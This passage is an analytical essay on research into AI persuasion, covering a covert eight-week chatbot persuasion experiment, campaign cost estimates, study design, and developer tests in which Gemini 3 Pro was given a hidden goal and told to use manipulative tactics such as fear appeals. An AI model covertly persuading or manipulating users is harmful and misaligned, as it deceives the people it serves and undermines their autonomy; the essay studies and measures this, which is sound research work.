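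The simple model also assumes that the effect of each exposure eventually fades completely. Long follow-ups of single conversations suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly, and one curve that fits them treats 14 percent of it as permanent. If that is right, the total effect of repeated exposure has no ceiling. With weekly exposures of 1 pp each, the total after eight weeks is 4.3 pp under either assumption. After a year, it is about 5 pp if the effects fade completely at a steady rate and about 11 pp if 14 percent of each is permanent. A two-month experiment could therefore miss the difference.

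### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Joshua Kalla, a political scientist who also worked on the canvassing experiments, has tested repeated exposure in something close to ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the same kind of chatbot without the covert persuasion. A third group used this unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

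Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects would change the share of people giving a particular answer by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 9 percentage points, about what other experiments find just after a conversation. Participants' opinions on the policy were therefore not unusually hard to shift, so that doesn't explain why the covert effect was small.

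An effect of 0.034 is less than 1 percentage point on the same scale, and it may be hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, and adjusting for first answers removed half of the variance, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.09. Even the top of that range is a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

Apart from secrecy, the two treatments differed in how they raised the subject. The open conversation put it in front of everyone and presumably kept to it, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening. Secrecy itself probably didn't make the covert version weak. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that announcing the AI's intent to persuade did not clearly weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, while *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces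 persuasion. If openness makes no difference or reduces persuasion, a covert chatbot that argued as much as the open one should have done at least as well.

Part of the gap may come from politeness, which could raise ratings after an open conversation but not after persuasion people never noticed. The rest probably comes from how much argument people received and how long before the survey they received it.

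The same small total could come from many weak exposures or a few strong ones. If the policy came up once a week and each effect faded at the steady rate above, each exposure would have added about 0.008 standard deviations, or 0.2 pp. If it came up only once, four weeks before the survey, that exchange would have added about 0.08 standard deviations, or 2 pp, more than a fifth of the effect of a conversation devoted to the subject. The first case suggests that covert arguments barely work. In the second, they work moderately well but people rarely encounter them, so a subject that came up more often could shift opinion much more.

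Under the weekly assumption, the model's rough estimate is that a year-long experiment would find an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations if each exposure's effect faded steadily, and about 0.09 if 14 percent of it were permanent. These effects, equal to 1 or 2 percentage points, are far below the immediate effect of one open conversation.

### How often politics comes up

Most chatbot use seems to offer few openings for political persuasion. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one or fourteen days. Of these users, 84.4 percent said they used AI most often for productivity. The paper also cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing together made up 77 percent of use.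 Some of the questions about information will have been political, but a single economic policy can account for only a small share of them.

Suppose someone has five conversations a day with a chatbot, and one in 500 touches on the policy. Over eight weeks she has 280 conversations, so the policy comes up about 0.6 times on average. If it comes up at random, 57 percent of such users never discuss it with the chatbot, so the chatbot has no chance to persuade them about it.

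Elections presumably create more occasions for chatbots to influence political opinions. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a preliminary Princeton University audit in which 167 people in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts after the November midterms. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of the user, its answers leaned slightly towards that user's party (0.08 standard deviations, p = .07). The audit did not measure whether the answers affected users' opinions. But if the lean is real, ordinary personalisation does the opposite of Kalla's chatbot, which argued against what each person already thought. It would be more likely to strengthen people's views than to change them.

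### Slanted summaries and writing assistants

A chatbot can also influence people without arguing. In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* experiment, the slant of AI-written summaries of historical events affected readers' opinions. The researchers think such effects could compound as people rely on chatbots for more of what they read.

Writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence, may work differently, because the user adopts the words as her own. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that favoured one answer were more likely to argue for it, and in a survey afterwards their own views were closer to it too. Research in *Science Advances* (2026) also found that biased writing assistants shift users' attitudes.

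This is good evidence that people can be influenced without asking for it or expecting it. Kalla's attempt to do this with a covert chatbot was much less successful. The most likely reason for the difference is that the researchers chose the subject in these experiments. Everyone in the study by Jakesch and colleagues had to write about social media, so everyone given the biased assistant immediately saw its suggestions on that subject. In ordinary use, someone might ask for help with an essay on social media once a year.

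Repeated exposure adds little if each effect fades quickly. Suppose a slanted summary moves readers by 2 percentage points, and they read a summary on a related subject every month. If 60 percent of the effect fades each month, the total levels off at 3.3 points, not much more than the effect of one summary. The shift would be large only if people met the same slant at least every week or if part of each effect were permanent. A follow-up after one summary could measure how fast the effect fades, but not whether the tenth summary adds as much as the first.

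### Receiving and accepting a message

Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message, which means encountering it and paying attention, and only then can she accept or reject it. For a whole population:

average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Survey experiments usually expose nearly all participants to a persuasive message and measure how much it changes their opinions. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate both how many people would receive such a message and how much it would persuade them.

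In an experiment with 5,198 Americans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each moved people by about 9 points on an index of three questions, converted here to a 0 to 100 scale. Five weeks later, about 5 points of each effect remained. In a second experiment on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer Claude model.

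To estimate the cost of getting people to receive the message, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. A second campaign offered $1 for a conversation. They then divided the cost of each contact by a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in the share of people who support the policy:

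| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, the same plus a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The comparison looks favourable to chatbots mainly because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its survey effect in the real world, but that a video would keep only 1 percent because people look away or don't listen. The 1 percent was the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed, whose median was 14 percent. With their other numbers unchanged, persuading a voter by video costs $1 divided by the share of the effect that remains, or about $7 at 14 percent. Videos become cheaper than every chatbot option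 once they keep a little over 2 percent of their effect.

The two may warrant different treatment, since a person typing replies to a chatbot must be paying at least some attention. But people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific participants did, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their estimate of the chatbot's effect too high. If a chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

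The estimates of scale are less sensitive to this choice. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (about 0.9 percent) had a conversation in which they wrote at least twice. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations. Even if the chatbot had the same effect as in the survey, those conversations would add about 57,000 supporters, an average effect of about 0.04 percentage points among everyone who saw the advertisement.

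Campaigns in the 2026 midterms had similar difficulty starting conversations. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says the firm sent more than 3 million texts written by AI agents, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per hundred texts, though some people may have received several texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied.

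Newer models have probably changed how persuasive conversations are more than how many people start one. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that current LLMs outperform standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If a better model doubles the effect on people who talk with it, the cost per persuaded voter halves, but the average effect across everyone contacted stays small if only one person in a hundred starts a conversation.

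### Whether survey experiments overstate real influence

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint on AI and online information, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve on a large scale.

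Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion has hardly worked outside studies. His main evidence is the midterms, in which Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising but Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasion by conversation, because it concerns advertisements and because polls can miss by four points for many reasons. A chatbot that talked with 1 percent of voters and moved them by 5 points would change the result by 0.05 points, too little to detect in an election. The low reply rates support his argument better, because they directly measure how few people receive the message.

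AI persuasion may change people's behaviour as well as their survey answers. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised more real money for charity than professional canvassers did. This answers the objection that the effects are limited to survey answers, but not the objection about attention, because the researchers had also recruited these people and arranged the conversation.

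Some persuaders already have people's attention. A campaign has to pay for every conversation, but a company that runs a popular chatbot, or a government that controls the company, could slant answers to questions people were going to ask anyway. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* names state control over AI development as one of the areas where political effects are likely to be greatest. Chen and colleagues also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them, an effect that a study of single conversations cannot measure.

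Kalla's experiment is the closest test of this possibility, and its result is fairly reassuring for one policy over eight weeks. But a small average effect could still matter if the chatbot had enough users, since a shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million people is 100,000 people. Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's view, so supporters and opponents of the policy moved in opposite directions and their shifts largely cancelled out. A chatbot that took the same side with everyone would shift the overall balance of opinion, though probably by less than 1 point on average, because many of its users would already agree.

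## What a sound test of AI persuasion has to include

No study described so far could show both how much of an opinion shift lasts and whether persuasion backfires on moralised issues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had a large sample and waited up to ten months, but they followed up with people only once, and debaters had picked the issues. Sheen followed up three times but had only 85 people left in the control group. To answer both questions in one experiment, researchers would have to do everything in this table.

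| What the researchers do | Why |
|---|---|
| Choose issues in advance that vary in moral conviction and polarisation | Otherwise they may end up with the issues that are easiest to argue |
| Give the control group a neutral conversation and survey it at every wave | Opinions drift between surveys |
| Follow up at least twice | A single follow-up can't show whether the fading slows down |
| Report the recontact effect in points beside retention | A percentage of a small immediate effect is very uncertain |
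| Compare who returned in each group, and calculate how different the missing people would have to be to change the result | People who changed back may be less willing to return |
| Specify the backfire tests before collecting data | Among many subgroups, some show reversals by chance |
| Record what people do as well as what they think | A method that changes attitudes may not change behaviour |

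### Issues, controls and timing

Moral conviction and polarisation often go together, so an experiment that compared only abortion with a new runway could not separate their effects. Researchers also need polarised issues that involve little moral conviction, such as corporation tax, and moral issues that are not very polarised, such as eating meat. They need several issues for each combination, because any two issues differ in other ways, such as how much people already know about them. They should also measure each participant's moral conviction before the conversation.

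An Italian study shows why every wave needs a control group. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had people talk with an LLM once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They invited 2,545 people, of whom 814 completed all four conversations, and analysed data from 770. After each conversation, participants reported how much it had changed their views. People who trusted AI more reported more change, but they may have been more willing to credit the AI with changing their minds. Everyone talked with an AI about their assigned topic, so any change could also have come from a month of news or from thinking about the same topic every week.

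Follow-ups at one and three months could show whether the fading slows down. If 40 percent of an effect remains after one month and it keeps shrinking by the same proportion each month, 6 percent will remain after three months. The two slowing curves that fit the British results predict 16 and 24 percent. A third follow-up after ten months or more would show how much is left by then.

A follow-up can change the result by reminding people of the conversation. To check for this, researchers could randomly leave some people in each group out of the first follow-up and see whether the effect at the second follow-up differs for them.

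The plan for the backfire test should name the subgroup, such as strong opponents of the policy with a strong moral conviction, and the size of reversal that would matter. It should also include a measure on which those opponents can register even stronger opposition, such as a choice between a petition for the policy and one against it.

### How many people the test needs

The required sample depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two equal groups, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the formula is:

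people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. SD is the residual standard deviation, the spread left in the later ratings after adjusting for the first ones. If SD is 20 points, the formula becomes 6,272 ÷ effect².

| Effect | People per group who answer | Recruits per group if 40% return |
|---|---|---|
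| 12.9 pp | 38 | 95 |
| 5 pp | 251 | 628 |
| 1.9 pp | 1,737 | about 4,340 |

The top row shows the AI's immediate effect in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, and the bottom row shows what remained five to ten months later. The effect shrank to about a seventh of its original size, so detecting it takes about 46 times as many people. If 69 percent came back for the last survey, as in that study, about 2,520 recruits per group would be enough, so paying people well for that survey may be cheaper than recruiting more at the start.

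A residual standard deviation of 20 points is plausible for a late follow-up. It assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that the first and last ratings correlate at 0.6. If the last rating is taken on the day of the conversation, the correlation might be 0.9. The residual standard deviation would then be about 11 points, and a dozen people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 12.9 pp.

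Comparing effects across kinds of issue or person takes far more people than measuring an average effect. Suppose the effect after a month is 7 pp among people with weak moral convictions and 2 pp among those with strong ones. Each half of the sample gives an estimate with twice the error variance of the full sample, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances. Detecting the 5 pp difference therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 5 pp, or about 1,000 per group. For a difference of 1.9 pp, about 6,950 people per group would have to return for the follow-up. A realistic plan would compare people with strong and weak convictions after a month and test only the average effect after that.

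Showing that people resisted persuasion also requires a large sample. If a conversation truly has no effect, researchers need about 2,100 people per group for an 80 percent chance that the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies within 2 points of zero. A study with 100 strong opponents could detect a large backfire, but it couldn't show that their opinions hadn't changed.

### What developers and universities measure now

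Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test by an AI developer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About two thirds of the participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. The rest of the participants read cards with arguments or reviews that favoured one side.

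Because the cards also tried to persuade, the experiments measure how persuasive the AI was compared with the cards, rather than its whole effect. On health, people who talked with the AI that had no instruction to manipulate were less likely to strengthen a belief in the intended direction than people who read the cards. The cards may have been more persuasive, so this result doesn't by itself show that the AI backfired.

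The experiments also can't measure backfire well, because Akbulut and colleagues counted people who started on the opposite side as persuaded only if they crossed the midpoint of the 0 to 100 scale. A move from 20 to 45 therefore counted the same as a move from 20 to 5. Participants rated their beliefs before and after a single session, and the paper reports no later survey.

When the AI was instructed to manipulate people, 30.3 percent of its replies about policy contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent without that instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy. Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring opinions, even though it costs much less than recruiting thousands of people.

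Google DeepMind uses this kind of experiment to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more manipulative than the comparison without AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and did not reach the company's warning level. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the relevant threshold as exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably result. The definition sets no minimum duration for the change. That may be sensible for investments, where a belief that lasts an hour can cost someone her savings, but duration matters much more for public opinion.

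xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a test of manipulation without any human participants. The model plays a word game called MakeMeSay, in which it has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a codeword without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games, and the older Grok 4 won 13 percent. xAI calls the game particularly simple and concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

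Experiments with people suggest that a model with a low score in this game can still be persuasive. Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed it to argue for the theories. It also changed political opinions when Chen and colleagues at Yale University compared frontier models. In the second of their two experiments, Grok 4 raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 19 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

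The Yale researchers preregistered their experiments and included a control group that watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. But they asked for opinions only immediately after the conversation. They also covered just two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Both issues divide the American parties, so the experiments can't show whether polarisation makes people harder to persuade.

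### Actions that outlast an opinion

The strongest argument for measuring behaviour comes from the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. Across the 15 versions of the AI in that experiment, those that people said they learned more from tended to change attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not tend to gain more signatures (−0.15).

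In the second experiment, supplying information about the issue raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people make a concrete plan for when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. A campaign that picked its strategy by its effect on attitudes might well have chosen to supply information and collected fewer signatures.

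The correlations between the effects on attitudes and on signing are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. They are also correlations across versions of the AI, so they don't show whether the people whose attitudes changed most were the ones who signed.

A signature or a vote can matter even if the attitude behind it fades. A vote still counts if the voter changes her mind the next morning, and the winner stays in office for years. The petition's organisers keep the signature and an email address they can use to ask for more support. In the first petition experiment, people gave the sponsoring organisation 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus, and it could spend that money regardless of what they later thought.

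Most of the extra signatures in these experiments came from people who already supported the petition, so there was often no new attitude to fade. A follow-up that measured only attitudes could find no change and miss the conversation's main result. Researchers could instead check whether people stay on the organisation's mailing list, sign again or vote. In the United States, public records show whether someone voted, though not for whom.

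### The case for measuring only on the day

Immediate measures give results quickly, which is useful because AI models change quickly. Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2025 and a second in November because newer models had appeared. By the end of a ten-month follow-up, developers would have replaced most of the models tested.

Comparing models also takes far fewer participants when opinions are measured on the day of the conversation. If one model moves people by 12 pp and another by 9 pp, about 700 people per model are enough to detect the difference. If 14 percent of each effect remains ten months later, the difference shrinks to 0.42 pp, and detecting it would take about 35,600 people per model, which hardly anyone could afford when ranking several models.

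Ranking models by their immediate effect is a good guide to their lasting influence only if their effects fade at similar rates. If 10 percent of a 12 percentage-point effect lasts and 20 percent of a 9-point effect does, the model that was weaker at first ends up ahead, by 1.8 points to 1.2. No follow-up described so far has compared retention between models. Other findings have not held across models. In an experiment at Yale, an instruction to use information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 to 11 percentage points.

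A reasonable compromise would be to measure the immediate effect of every new model and the lasting effect of only some. A model with almost no immediate effect probably has no lasting one either, because effects that grow with time are rare. If a model persuades far better than its predecessors, its developer could begin the follow-up before release and publish the results later.

### Leaving people persuaded

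To measure how long persuasion lasts, researchers have to leave it uncorrected until the follow-up. Most prefer to end the session with a debrief, which explains the study and sometimes corrects what the AI said. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a required quiz. After a debrief that thorough, a follow-up would measure the combined remaining effect of the persuasion and the correction.

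Delaying the debrief is easier to justify for some topics than others. An accurate argument for a tax on air travel does about as much harm as a newspaper column, which people read without a debrief. A false claim about a vaccine or an investment could lead someone to make an irreversible decision, so researchers should correct it the same day, even if they then can't measure how long the false belief would have lasted. Akbulut and colleagues reduced the danger by inventing the supplements and investment funds in their study. But participants won't hear about an invented supplement again, so their opinions about it might last longer than opinions about a real one.

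Election studies need a stricter rule, because a debrief after polling day comes too late. Researchers can randomly assign half of the persuaded participants to each side so that the experiment has little effect on the overall result, but it may still change how some individuals vote.

Dropout causes an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. If researchers give the debrief only at the end of the last survey, and 40 percent of 4,340 persuaded people come back, about 2,600 never receive it. Researchers should send it to everyone when the study ends, including those who dropped out. They can also tell people at the start that the AI will try to persuade them and that a full explanation will come later, although this might weaken the persuasion somewhat.

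Researchers could also measure the debrief's effect by giving it to a random half of participants on the day and to the rest after the last survey. This would help interpret earlier studies. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' standard procedure, participants read an explanation of the study's purpose at the end of the session. If the people who returned a month later had also read it, the 36 to 42 percent of the opinion change that remained may understate how much lasts without a debrief.
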